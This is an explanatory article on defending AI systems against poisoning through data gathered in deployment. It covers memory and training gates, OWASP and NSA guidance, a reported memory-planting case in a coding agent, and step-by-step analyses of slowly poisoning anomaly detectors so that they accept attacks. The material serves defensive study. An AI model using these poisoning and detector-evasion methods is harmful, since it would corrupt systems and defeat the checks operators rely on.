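# Checking Data from Deployment Before It Changes an AI System's Weights or Memory

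## How deployed systems learn from use, and where data can be checked

Many AI systems keep changing after their developers release them. A company may train the next version of a chat model on people's conversations with the current one. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser) may save notes for its later sessions. In this cycle, called a learning loop, data from use changes the system's weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) or its memory, and so changes its later behavior.

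A learning loop lets a system adapt to the people who use it. It also gives those people, and anyone whose web page or document the system reads, some influence over its later behavior. Poisoning is the abuse of that influence, in which someone supplies data for the system to learn from in order to make it behave as they want. The defenses in this area are gates, which are checks or rules that determine whether, when and with what weight a piece of data enters the learning loop.

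### Training and memory

In training, the developer logs conversations, ratings or outcomes (such as whether a programmer kept the code a model suggested), turns the logs into a dataset and adjusts the weights to fit it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use in this way. The changes reach users only when the developer releases a new version, which may take hours or months, and they then apply to all users.

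Persistent memory consists of text or records that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones, without any change to the model's weights. The software saves a note, retrieves it when it seems relevant, and adds it to the model's input. The effect can begin in the next session. It is usually limited to one user or organization, although some agents share a common store.

Memory poisoning is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which text in a model's input works as an instruction that the user never gave. They differ in how long the effect lasts. Prompt injection typically loses its effect when the conversation ends, according to David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who was interviewed for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). A planted memory may come back weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

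### A rating on its way into the weights

Suppose a user asks a chat model which of two database libraries is safer, reads the answer and clicks "thumbs up". Developers can place a gate at any of seven points along that click's path through the loop.

At collection, the developer decides whether to log the click and whether to record the account, time and model version with it. Nobody can later reconstruct information that wasn't logged. At admission, filters remove spam, duplicates and anything suspicious. Most of these filters are per-item checks, which examine each sample on its own. At weighting, the developer decides how much the click counts, which matters a lot if the same account has clicked 500 times today.

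The update is the training run itself. Until it starts, the click is a separate row in a table, and somebody can delete it. Training then mixes the click's effect into the weights with the effects of all the other data. Developers therefore save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, before training, and they can limit how much any batch of data changes the weights.

At release, the developer tests the new version before it replaces the old one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports that under continual learning, where a system retrains on new data as it arrives, developers must reassess security with every new version, possibly several times a day. After release, other software can still check the system's actions and block a harmful output or ask a person to confirm it. If the weights are poisoned, this check stops only that one output and leaves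 the weights unchanged.

The remaining option is to undo the training. The developer can go back to the earlier checkpoint, losing everything good that the model has learned since, and then train again without the bad data. Retraining this way requires knowing which data were bad.

### A web page on its way into memory

Suppose an agent is comparing suppliers for an office. It reads a claim on a web page that invoices from a certain firm need no second approval, and it saves the claim in a short note.

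At collection, the system can check whether a web page should be able to cause a memory write at all. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats authorization as the central issue at this point, because without an explicit check of the source, outside content enters memory as if the user had endorsed it. At admission, the system can store the note without yet using it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which every write goes to a quarantined tier. A validation step moves a record into live use only after checking that its source is trusted and that whoever authorized it still has the authority to do so. The paper calls validation "the missing gate" because most memory software makes a record live as soon as it is written. At weighting, the system can give the note a trust score, which later raises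 or lowers its rank.

Software regularly updates memory by merging, summarizing and compressing old notes to save space. Laundering happens during these updates, when a trusted component summarizes, merges or repeats untrusted data and the record of its origin is lost. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, describes a home-made health-data agent in which this can easily happen. The software saves the assistant's summary of what a tool returned, never the raw output. This keeps hostile text from entering the store verbatim, but a false claim that survives into the summary is stored under the label "assistant", with only the tool's name as a clue to its source. Lin and colleagues add that this process may make a poisoned entry more influential, since a general "lesson" distilled from it can rank higher in later searches and seem more authoritative than the original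 note.

A memory record is released when it becomes live or moves from one person's store into a shared one. In many systems, release is not a separate step.

Retrieval has no counterpart in training, because weights affect every answer while a note has no effect until the software fetches it. A gate at retrieval can refuse notes from another user, rank untrusted notes low, and control where in the model's input a note appears. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, describes a case involving placement. Cisco researchers found that approving the installation of a package a project needs, an ordinary step in programming, could plant text in the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The text then reached the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model follows with high priority. Anthropic's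 fix removed user memories from the system prompt, which closed the high-priority path Cisco had identified but did not by itself keep hostile text out of memory.

At the action stage, when the agent is about to pay the invoice, a rule can require a person's approval regardless of what is in the note. Undoing the note means deleting it and every summary and index entry derived from it, but restoring the memory store does not recover a payment already made. Ding and colleagues distinguish three operations that are all called rollback: reverting the stored record, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect outside the system.

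### Six kinds of gate

- Provenance tracking keeps with each item a record of its origin and of the earlier items behind it. The record has to survive every copy and summary, or laundering defeats it.
- Quarantine holds data apart from the learning loop until a delay has passed or the data meets some condition. The wait is useful if evidence arrives in the meantime: a complaint, a correction to the page, a ban on the account.
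- An influence cap limits how much one user or source can change the result of learning. The operator need not know which sources are hostile, since the cap applies to everyone.
- Outlier detection picks out items that look unlike the rest. Drift detection watches for drift, gradual change in incoming data or in the system's behavior, whether innocent or induced. Both need a baseline of what is normal, and an attacker who can shift the baseline can avoid the alarm.
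- Human review has a person approve, correct or reject data, or an action that rests on it. People are slow and expensive, so they mostly see a sample, or whatever another gate has flagged.
- Rollback returns weights or memory to an earlier state. How well it works depends on dwell time, the time between the entry of poison and its discovery, because a long dwell time means an older saved state and more good learning to throw away.

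The six depend on one another more than a list suggests. According to Lin and colleagues, some have to be built before others, because verified deletion needs rollback, rollback needs provenance, and provenance needs authorization at the moment of writing. An operator who never recorded where a note came from can still restore last month's snapshot, but has no good way to tell whether that snapshot was already contaminated.

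Ding and colleagues make the same dependence concrete by writing a memory record as s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩. Here v is the content, a is the authority behind the record, c is the users and tasks it may serve, m is whether anyone may revise it, p is its provenance, r is its links to the decisions it influenced, k is its type, such as evidence or policy, and τ is a timestamp. Most memory systems represent only v explicitly, so even a well-designed gate that relies on p or r would lack the data it needs.

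### Why slow, distributed poisoning is the hard test

Much poisoned data is crude, and simple checks stop a good deal of it. Slow, distributed poisoning is harder to catch because the attacker spreads it over time, accounts or entries so that no single item looks abnormal.

Suppose a service collects 1,000,000 items a day, and 1,000 of them are poisoned. A per-item check catches half of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 500 poisoned items and 9,990 clean ones, or 10,490 in all, so fewer than one flagged item in twenty is poisoned. At one minute per item, reviewing them takes about 175 hours a day, or full shifts for about 22 people. The other 500 poisoned items pass, so the check cuts the share of poison in the training data from 0.1% to about 0.05%. Whether that is enough depends on how much poison the attacker needs.

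These figures assume that the check can partly recognize poison. If the attacker rewrites each item until it looks like ordinary traffic, the check flags poison at the same 1% rate as everything else, catching 10 items and letting 990 through. It still flags 10,000 items a day, but only one in a thousand of them is poison, the same proportion as in the unfiltered stream, so the reviewers would do as well with a random sample. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because to catch half of the poison the operator would have to flag half of all items, or 500,000 a day.

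Anything left to detect lies in the relations between items. A thousand ratings that each mildly favor the same obscure database library form a pattern, even if no single rating is suspicious. But finding that pattern requires someone to think of counting ratings by library, and an attacker can choose a pattern that nobody is counting. The same problem occurs in memory on a smaller scale. Lin and colleagues note that a cluster of subtly biased memories may shift an agent's behavior long before any single entry triggers a safety classifier.

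The other gates do not depend on an item looking odd, but attackers can get around each one. With a cap of five items per account per day, submitting 1,000 poisoned items in a day requires 200 accounts. This makes the attack harder, but it does not stop an attacker who already controls 1,000 accounts. If each account submits one item, provenance records will accurately show 1,000 different users. If nothing exposes the poison during a quarantine, the quarantine only delays it. A human reviewer who reads one harmless-looking item has no more information than the software had.

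Drift detection can miss poison that is added slowly, just as per-item checks can miss poison that is spread across many items. Suppose an operator tracks how often a model recommends the obscure library and sets an alarm for any change of more than one percentage point from the previous month. Poison that adds half a point a month never triggers the alarm, and after a year the share is six points higher. Comparing each month with a fixed January baseline would trigger the alarm in the third month, but it could also trigger the alarm if the library had just become popular. Slow poisoning also makes rollback harder, because after a year no recent checkpoint is clean.

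### What OWASP and the security agencies recommend

Two sets of official advice address data from deployment, one mostly for memory and one mostly for training data. OWASP (2025), compiled with more than 100 contributors, lists the ten most critical security risks for AI agents, with memory and context poisoning sixth (ASI06). In May 2025, the US National Security Agency released *AI Data Security*, written with two other US agencies and with Australian, New Zealand and British partners. It recommends that organizations that use AI systems in their daily work hold user feedback to the same security standards as training data and validate the model again each time new feedback enters the model.

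| Gate | OWASP's ASI06 guidelines, as Velida quotes them | NSA and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracking | Source attribution; no automatic return of an agent's own output to trusted memory | Signed, append-only ledger of data changes; signatures on data for fine-tuning and human-feedback training |
| Quarantine and delay | Quarantine for suspected poison; expiry of unverified entries | For crowd-sourced sites, a freeze on edits until review |
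| Influence caps | None as such; trust scores and separate stores for each customer come nearest | For web data, trust in a claim only when many sites carry it |
| Outlier and drift detection | A scan of every write; alerts on suspicious updates or frequencies | Anomaly detection and data cleaning before every training run; monitoring of inputs and outputs |
| Human review | For high-risk actions, and as one of two conditions for using high-impact memories | Review by trusted curators |
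| Rollback | Snapshots and version control | The ledger, which helps trace the source of bad data |

Some of this already exists as software. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes Agent Memory Guard as OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06. The tool screens every read and write between an agent and its memory, then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks it. Its core detectors look for tampering, signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets, changes to protected fields and abnormal size. These checks are sensible, but a patient attacker can write entries that show none of these signs.

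Expiry is more promising against slow poisoning because it doesn't depend on a message's content. Velida sketches a rule that multiplies a message's trust score by e^(−0.01 × age in days) and leaves out anything below 0.5 unless a person has verified it. A message that starts with full trust drops out after about 69 days. This limits how long a planted entry can last, though an attacker with continuing access can plant another.

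The agencies' signatures and ledgers have a different limit. A signature proves that nobody has altered a rating since the operator signed it, but not that the rating was honest when it arrived. This matters because poisoned data enters a learning loop through the normal channel, from real accounts. The NSA and its partners acknowledge a related weakness in delay and review, which depend on curators recognizing malicious edits and work less well against subtle edits that look valid to a human reader.

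The agencies' advice on drift is harder to defend for systems that learn from use. They write that gradual change is more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This may well be a good rule of thumb for most incidents, but someone following it could mistake slow poisoning for harmless drift. One remedy the agencies list for drift is to retrain regularly on the latest data, which could include the poisoned data.

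## Outlier and drift detection in network monitors retrained on live traffic

Researchers first analyzed slow poisoning mathematically in network monitors, between about 2006 and 2012. These monitors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something lies too far from it. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software people run, so operators keep retraining the monitor on recent traffic, usually after discarding whatever it flagged. The threshold that triggers an alarm then also determines which traffic the next version learns from.

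These monitors are tiny compared with a chat model, but the theorems about them still hold because they concern averages and thresholds, which much newer gates also use, including drift detectors for agent memory.

### Dragging a circle

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed one of the simplest detectors. It turns each item of traffic into a point x. For a web request, the coordinates reflect which three-byte sequences the request contains. The detector keeps the average c of the points it has learned from and accepts a new point if its distance from c is at most r. In two dimensions, the points it treats as normal are those within a circle of radius r around c. Each accepted point then enters the average, so the circle moves slightly toward it.

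The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit (input that takes advantage of a software flaw) that lies outside the circle. The attacker cannot alter stored data but can send new points, and Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state exactly. The attacker's best move is to send a point at the edge of the circle, in the direction of the exploit. This point passes the per-item check, so the detector accepts it, and the center and edge of the circle move toward the exploit. The attacker then sends the next point at the new edge, and each later point passes the check in the same way.

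Let D be the distance the center has moved toward the exploit, measured in radii. An exploit that starts 1.2 radii from the center gets through once D reaches 0.2. The work needed to move the center that far depends on what the detector does with old data.

Take first a detector that never forgets. It starts with n honest points, so the attacker's k-th point is one of n + k in the average. That point lies one radius from the center and therefore moves it by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i attack points the total shift is

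D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

A shift of D takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points, so the effort grows exponentially with the shift. Nelson and Joseph proved a result of this kind in 2006. However, the attacker slows down only because the detector has nearly stopped learning. After a million points, a new point has a weight of one millionth, even if it reflects a legitimate change that the operator wants the detector to follow.

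Practical detectors therefore discard old data, for example by averaging over a fixed window of n points and removing one whenever another arrives. In the version that is easiest to analyze, the detector removes a copy of the current center c when a new point x arrives, so the center moves to c + (x − c)/n. An attack point at the edge is one radius from the center, so each one moves the center by 1/n of a radius, and after i attack points the total shift in radii is D = i/n. Removing a random old point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov extend the conclusion to removing the oldest. They also tried replacing the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety in the window. In simulations the shift still grew linearly, and it grew faster in data with more dimensions.

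The remaining case puts a limit on the attacker. Each arriving point now comes from the attacker with probability v and otherwise from an honest user. An attack point pushes the center forward by 1/n of a radius, as before. Honest points are scattered around the original center, so an honest arrival pulls the current center back by D/n on average. The expected change per arrival is

v/n − (1 − v)D/n.

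At the start, D is zero and only the push acts. The pull grows as the center moves away, and the two cancel when D = v/(1 − v). After i arrivals, the expected shift is (1 − q^i) · v/(1 − v), where q = 1 − (1 − v)/n, so it approaches v/(1 − v) but never exceeds it.

When the attacker's share v is 5%, the ceiling on the center's displacement is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. It rises to one radius at 50% and nine at 90%. The ceiling does not depend on the window length n, so a longer window only slows the attacker. With a window of 1,000 points and a 5% share, the center gets 95% of the way to the ceiling within about 3,200 arrivals, and continuing the attack for years after that would move it very little further.

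The table gives the number of attack points needed for various shifts, calculated from these formulas with n = 1,000.

| Shift wanted, in radii | Unlimited history, attacker sends everything | Fixed window, attacker sends everything | Fixed window, attacker sends 50% | Fixed window, attacker sends 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 50 | 51 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 693 | Out of reach |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
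| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The threshold r is the same in every column and stops no attack points. When a threshold is learned from the data it screens, those data can move it. In the last two columns, honest traffic holds the center in place, and how firmly it does so depends on the attacker's share.

### What the ceiling depends on

The derivation assumes that honest points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution around the original center, that all of them lie within r of it, and that the attacker's share stays at v. It also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest point, wherever the circle moves. Kloft and Laskov call this last assumption rather artificial, and it fails badly for large shifts. Once the center has moved by r, every honest point on the far side of the original center lies outside the circle. If honest traffic is symmetric,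 that is at least half of it. The detector would discard those points, which would raise the attacker's share of the remaining data and move the circle further.

So the limit of one radius at v = 50% is not guaranteed for a detector that filters its own training data. The limit at 5% is much more reliable because such a small shift excludes few legitimate points.

Kloft and Laskov's repair is to watch the false-positive rate, the share of honest points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator reloads a safe earlier state and switches learning off. Under this rule, and with symmetric honest traffic, the expected shift stays below

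[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

For v = 5% this comes to 0.058 radii when α is 0.5%, and 0.080 radii when α is 2.5%, so the operator loses little of the original bound. Measuring α is difficult because it requires traffic known to be honest. Kloft and Laskov set aside 500 honest requests for this. They suggest that in practice an operator could hold incoming data for a period such as 24 hours, until there is enough for a confident estimate, and only then let the detector learn from it. The operator would still need some way to tell which of the held requests were honest.

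They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests recorded at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST, and on 20 types of exploit. When the attacker controlled all new traffic and the window held 250 points, poisoning succeeded for every type and never required overwriting more than 35% of the window. For an attacker who controls only part of the traffic, the smallest share that can work is v = D/(1 + D), where D is the exploit's distance outside the circle, measured in radii. D ranged from 0.058 to 0.179, so the critical share was between 5.5% and about 15%. For one exploit against Microsoft's IIS web server, the formula predicted a critical share of 15.2%. In simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

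That is a very good match, but the safety margin can be small. An attacker with 5% of traffic can move the center by 0.053 radii, and the nearest exploit was 0.058 radii away. The theorem limits how far the detector moves, but whether that movement is harmless depends on how close harmful inputs lie to normal ones.

The detector also does nothing to enforce v. On a busy site, an attacker may find it too expensive to generate 10% of the traffic. On a rarely visited page they might generate most of it, and the same goes for a chat model's ratings on some obscure subject. To hold v down, an operator needs a cap on each source and some way to tell sources apart. (Later researchers have derived certificates, meaning provable limits on the damage, that hold even against attackers who adapt while the system learns.)

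### The boiling frog on a backbone network

Real monitors often use something more complex than a circle. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned a well-known method for spotting floods of traffic on a backbone, the high-capacity links that join the parts of a large network. Their data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs, and gave the volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 readings per link each week.

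The method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links rises and falls together, so four such directions capture most of the normal variation on the Abilene network. The detector subtracts the part of the traffic that lies along those four directions and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, normally leaves a large remainder.

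PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so an attacker can influence it by adding traffic that varies a lot. In the experiment, the attacker controlled one hub and spent a week adding junk traffic, called chaff, along the route they meant to flood later. They varied the amount sharply. In the more effective version of the attack, they added more chaff whenever the link was already busy. When the operator retrained the detector on that week's traffic, its model of normal variation shifted toward the poisoned route, and a later flood there left a smaller remainder outside that model.

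When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. When the attacker raised traffic on the poisoned route by an average of 4%, the miss rate doubled, and with 10% extra traffic it reached 24%. Letting PCA use more directions did not help. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller study the next year, simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute slot of a week. In that study, 10% extra traffic raised the miss rate from 3.67% to 28%, and with 20% the detector did little better than random guessing.

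This could not have been predicted from the centroid theorem and the attacker's small share of traffic. In the centroid detector, no accepted point can move the center more than a point at the edge of the circle would. PCA squares deviations, so a few well-timed bursts can influence it far out of proportion to their volume. Capping how much traffic each source may send would therefore be a poor way to limit that source's effect on this detector.

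Rubinstein and colleagues named their slow version of the attack after the folk tale of the frog that stays in gradually heated water. The attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more every week. Each week the detector removes the traffic it flags as anomalous, and the operator trains the next detector on the rest. After three weeks, the miss rate reached 50% when traffic on the poisoned links grew by 5% a week, and passed 70% when it grew by 15% a week. An attacker poisoning for only one week would need to raise traffic by about 18% to reach a 50% miss rate.

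The researchers also tracked how much chaff the detector rejected. At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5% a week, it rejected a fairly constant 5% or so of the chaff. At 15% it rejected considerably more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate fell to the level of the slower schedules. By then the detector had been retrained on chaff that had slipped through earlier, which made it accept more.

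The boiling-frog results come from simulated weeks of traffic. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that PCA did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore fitted a model to one real week and generated more weeks like it, with no underlying change between them. They argue that this should be the easy case for a detector, so failing there counts more heavily against it. That seems right, but it is less clear that the figure of 50% in three weeks would carry over to a live network, where legitimate changes in traffic might hide the chaff or cancel its effect.

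### ANTIDOTE

Rubinstein and colleagues' defense, ANTIDOTE, keeps the general design and replaces the two parts that the attacker was moving.

The first part is the set of learned directions. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the greatest variance, while ANTIDOTE looks for those with the greatest median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For example, the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a MAD of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, the standard deviation rises to about 22.6, but the MAD is still 1. ANTIDOTE also centers the data on a kind of median instead of the mean. No efficient exact method exists for finding the best directions under this measure, so ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm called PCA-GRID, which searches a grid of angles and refines the best candidate.

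ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold. The original detector set it by assuming that the remainders follow a bell curve, but large remainders were more common in the Abilene data than a bell curve allows. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails. It estimates that distribution's center and spread from the median and the MAD too, because otherwise an attacker who could no longer tilt the directions might still be able to raise the threshold.

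Rubinstein and colleagues tested ANTIDOTE and ordinary PCA under the same poisoning. Attackers evaded ANTIDOTE less often, and it rejected more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly all routes through the network. Its advantage grew as attackers added more chaff. On clean traffic, its error rates were almost the same as those of ordinary PCA. In one example with 35% poisoning, ordinary PCA's main direction shifted sharply toward the target route, while ANTIDOTE's shifted noticeably less.

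This protection also depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. Statisticians describe robust estimates by their breakdown point, the fraction of the data that someone must control to move the estimate as far as they like. For the median and the MAD, it is one half. In the example above, an attacker who controlled three of the five readings could put the median anywhere. An attacker who controls less than half can still move the estimate somewhat, and a patient one can accumulate these small shifts over repeated retraining.

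### Filters that the attacker cannot move

An obvious remedy for a moving threshold is to fit the filter once, on data known to be clean, and keep it fixed. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when fixed filters protect a classifier that learns from one labeled example at a time, in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*.

Their classifier is logistic regression, which scores an example by a weighted sum of its features. After each example, it adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its error on that example. The adjustment always points along the example's feature vector, or directly against it if the label is negative. The examples a filter accepts therefore determine the directions in which anyone can push the weights.

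Wang and colleagues first consider a strong attacker, who sees the whole stream and can insert poison anywhere to bring the weights to a chosen target. If the filter accepts examples, even tiny ones, that push straight from the current weights toward the target, the attacker gets there fast, and each tenfold gain in precision takes only a fixed number of further examples. But if all the acceptable pushes fit inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no push in the target's direction, no amount of poison can bring the weights to the target. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the details.

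A common filter that limits only the size of an example always falls into the first category, because it accepts small examples pointing in any direction. A filter on the distance from the average of an example's class does better if it is tight enough. The strongest was the "slab" filter, which draws a line between the averages of the two classes and limits how far an example can be from its own class's average along that line. The researchers tried these filters on tumor records, film reviews and two sets of images, with 80 to 200 poison examples. The slab filter could block the attacks at settings that let through 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

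A weaker attacker can add poison only at preset positions and wants to cause errors throughout the stream. Clean examples repair the damage, at a speed that depends on how hard the task is. Wang and colleagues construct two cases with one poison example for every ten clean ones and only the size filter in place. In the first, there is a single feature, and each clean example contains everything the classifier needs to learn, so the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example involves only one of them. The attacker can then, with more than 99% probability, make the classifier wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples.

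One poison example can push all 10,000 weights at once. The size limit makes its push on any single weight a hundredth as strong as an honest example's, but the attacker sends about 1,000 poison examples for each honest example that involves that weight. The attacker's total push on the weight can therefore be up to ten times as strong as that of the honest examples. By contrast, Kloft and Laskov's formula caps the shift at a tenth of a radius for the same ratio of poison to clean data. Limiting the attacker's share of the data limits the total shift in a simple average, but anyone who wants to rely on such a bound for another kind of learner has to prove it for that learner.

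Like any fixed baseline, a fixed filter raises more false alarms as legitimate traffic drifts. Even without drift, a stricter filter discards more clean examples, leaving fewer to repair the damage from poisoning. In the experiments with 10% poison, error rates were mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the examples.

### Did neural networks solve the problem?

Early results suggested that newer detectors might resist gradual poisoning without added defenses. Many of these detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs normal data well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* compared an autoencoder with PCA in a loop where the detector's mistakes contaminate its next training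 set, and found that the autoencoder's sensitivity stayed more stable. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison an autoencoder that monitored a small water-treatment plant built for research. The autoencoder withstood all ten of the relevant attacks in the dataset.

Two years later, the same researchers and two new colleagues largely overturned that result in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022). They considered seven attacks on the plant in which someone falsifies a water-level sensor's readings, for example by reporting a nearly empty tank so that the pumps overfill it. The poisoner feeds the detector false readings that approach the planned attack step by step, and shrinks the step whenever a reading would raise an alarm. Although the detector learns only from data that raised no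 alarm, the simpler of two poisoning methods worked for all seven attacks when the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time. When the detector examined sequences of 10, 20 or 30 readings, the method failed only for an attack in which the reported water level falls by a millimeter every second.

Longer sequences did make poisoning more laborious. For one of the attacks, the number of poison samples rose from 1 to 32 as the sequence length went from 2 to 30. But Kravchik and colleagues found no limit like the one on an attacker who controls only a small share of the new data. In tests on artificial signals, they observed that with unlimited time they could get the detector to accept any attack that its output range allowed. This fits the earlier theory, since someone who has taken over a sensor supplies all of its new readings, so there are no new genuine ones to correct the model.

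Kravchik and colleagues give their attacker advantages that a real one might lack, including full knowledge of the model. They also point out that ordinary drift in the plant would eventually undo slow poisoning and that a human operator might notice a long attack. A running plant also responds to false readings, which can expose or weaken the poison. Autoencoders may still resist poisoning better than PCA, but that finding is a weak basis for trusting one to screen its own training data.

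*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studies gradual drift in simulated robots whose detectors compare events with a learned model of the world. Below a certain intensity, the detectors absorbed the drift and never raised an alarm. At somewhat higher intensities, a one-legged hopping robot fell over within about 30 steps of the drift's onset, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data to react. The study concerns robots rather than networks, and the drift is not an attempt to poison training, but any detector that waits for enough evidence to be sure may raise the alarm after the damage is done.

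Operators still want monitors that learn continually. *IDSForge*, a network intrusion detector described in October 2026, learns how benign traffic to each server behaves. In a test on five days of recorded traffic, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 97.55% after learning from Monday alone and 99.65% by the end of the week. Each daily update used only traffic already labeled as benign, so the test left out the screening that an attacker would try to get past. Outside the test, false alarms trigger the updates, whereas Kloft and Laskov would have the operator stop learning when false alarms rise. Either response can be right, because a rise may mean that benign traffic has changed or that poisoned data has shifted the model away from it, and the operator can't tell which from the number of alarms alone.

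## Delay and quarantine in a news classifier updated every month

Operators quarantine incoming data because they may be able to tell next month whether a change in it is innocent, even if they can't tell today. The delay leaves time for reviews and complaints, and it lets the operator compare the data with what arrives later. Suppose a thousand new accounts praise the same obscure database library in March and then never return. In March their ratings look like a surge of enthusiasm, and the first sign that the accounts were fake is their absence from April's logs.

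Wikipedia illustrates how useful a delay can be. It publishes snapshots of all its articles twice a month, and developers train language models on these instead of the live site. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied, because the copying runs so regularly. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the live article ten minutes later. By a conservative estimate, such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles if nothing else had stopped them.

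The paper's remedy is to hold the snapshot and apply only the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. If anyone could change the held copy, attackers could use the waiting period to delete good text. In 18 months of English Wikipedia edits, editors made half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding the snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the surviving vandalism by a factor of five.

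If F(T) is the share of bad items that somebody discovers within a delay T, then 1 − F(T) of them get through. The Wikipedia figures overstate F because they count only edits that somebody eventually reverted. Discovery is also slower on quiet articles and in languages with few moderators, which an attacker can target. For edits that look valid to every human reader, F may stay near zero however long the operator waits.

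### What a stale model costs

Delaying a model's training data by a month leaves the model a month out of date. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark for data that change over time, measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on newer headlines from the news site HuffPost. They sorted 79.40% of headlines correctly when the test came from the same period as the training data, but 70.42% when it came from later periods.

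For language models, the average loss from delay can be smaller. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models on web pages collected after the models' original data ended. On questions about later news, the average score rose by 0.043 on a 0-to-1 scale, and one model got slightly worse. But the updated models had a larger advantage on questions about more recent news, so a delay hurts most on the newest events. They also found that 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of carefully selected text worked as well as 40 billion tokens of more broadly selected text. They selected for educational quality, not safety, but the result suggests that an operator could discard a lot of doubtful data after a quarantine and still have a reasonably current model.

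Delay is harder to accept in an agent's memory, where a user who corrects the agent expects the correction to work the next day. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) includes quarantine and expiry in the memory mechanism. Some memory stores hold a note until other entries corroborate it, rather than for a fixed time.

### One classifier per month

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi introduced a defense that uses the age of data without excluding recent data or requiring anyone to detect the poison. Most earlier guarantees assumed a limit on the number of poisoned samples. Wang and Feizi objected that an attacker who can easily produce more samples than expected may quickly defeat such a defense. Later work on language models strengthens this objection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attacker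 needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples whether the dataset is small or large, so collecting more clean data gives little protection.

Wang and Feizi instead measure an attack in time. Its earliness is how long before the model's release the attacker started, and its duration is how long the attacker kept going. If the latest data are from month t, and the poisoned items date from month s to month e, then

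earliness τ = t − s + 1 and duration d = e − s + 1.

Suppose a classifier goes live at the end of December and the attacker's headlines date from May to July. The attack's earliness is eight months and its duration is three months; duration can never exceed earliness.

The attacker may submit any number of items with any content, but Wang and Feizi assume that nobody can forge the timestamps. That assumption is realistic for ratings or conversations that the operator's own servers log on arrival. It would be unrealistic for the publication date printed on a web page, but the operator could instead use the date it first downloaded the page. The operator should also train each month's classifier only once, so that a backdated item added later can't affect an old classifier.

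The defense, called temporal aggregation, trains a separate classifier on each month's data. It assigns each new headline the category that gets the most votes from the latest k classifiers.

An attack with earliness τ can corrupt at most the latest τ classifiers. The other k − τ learned only from data that predate the attack. Let N_c be the number of these older classifiers that vote for category c. The attack cannot change the answer y if

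N_y > N_c + τ for every other category c.

In words, the older classifiers must favor y by more votes than the attacker could add to a rival. (A fixed rule breaks ties, so equality is enough when that rule favors y.) The operator can check this condition for each headline without knowing whether an attack has occurred. If it holds for τ = 8, the answer is certified against any attack that began within the last eight months, meaning it would be the same without the attack.

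Suppose k = 24 and the latest eight months are poisoned, leaving sixteen older classifiers. If these vote 13 to 3 for "politics" over "business", the attacker can add at most eight votes for "business", and "politics" still wins by 13 to 11. If they vote 11 to 5 for "politics", the same eight votes let "business" win by 13 to 11.

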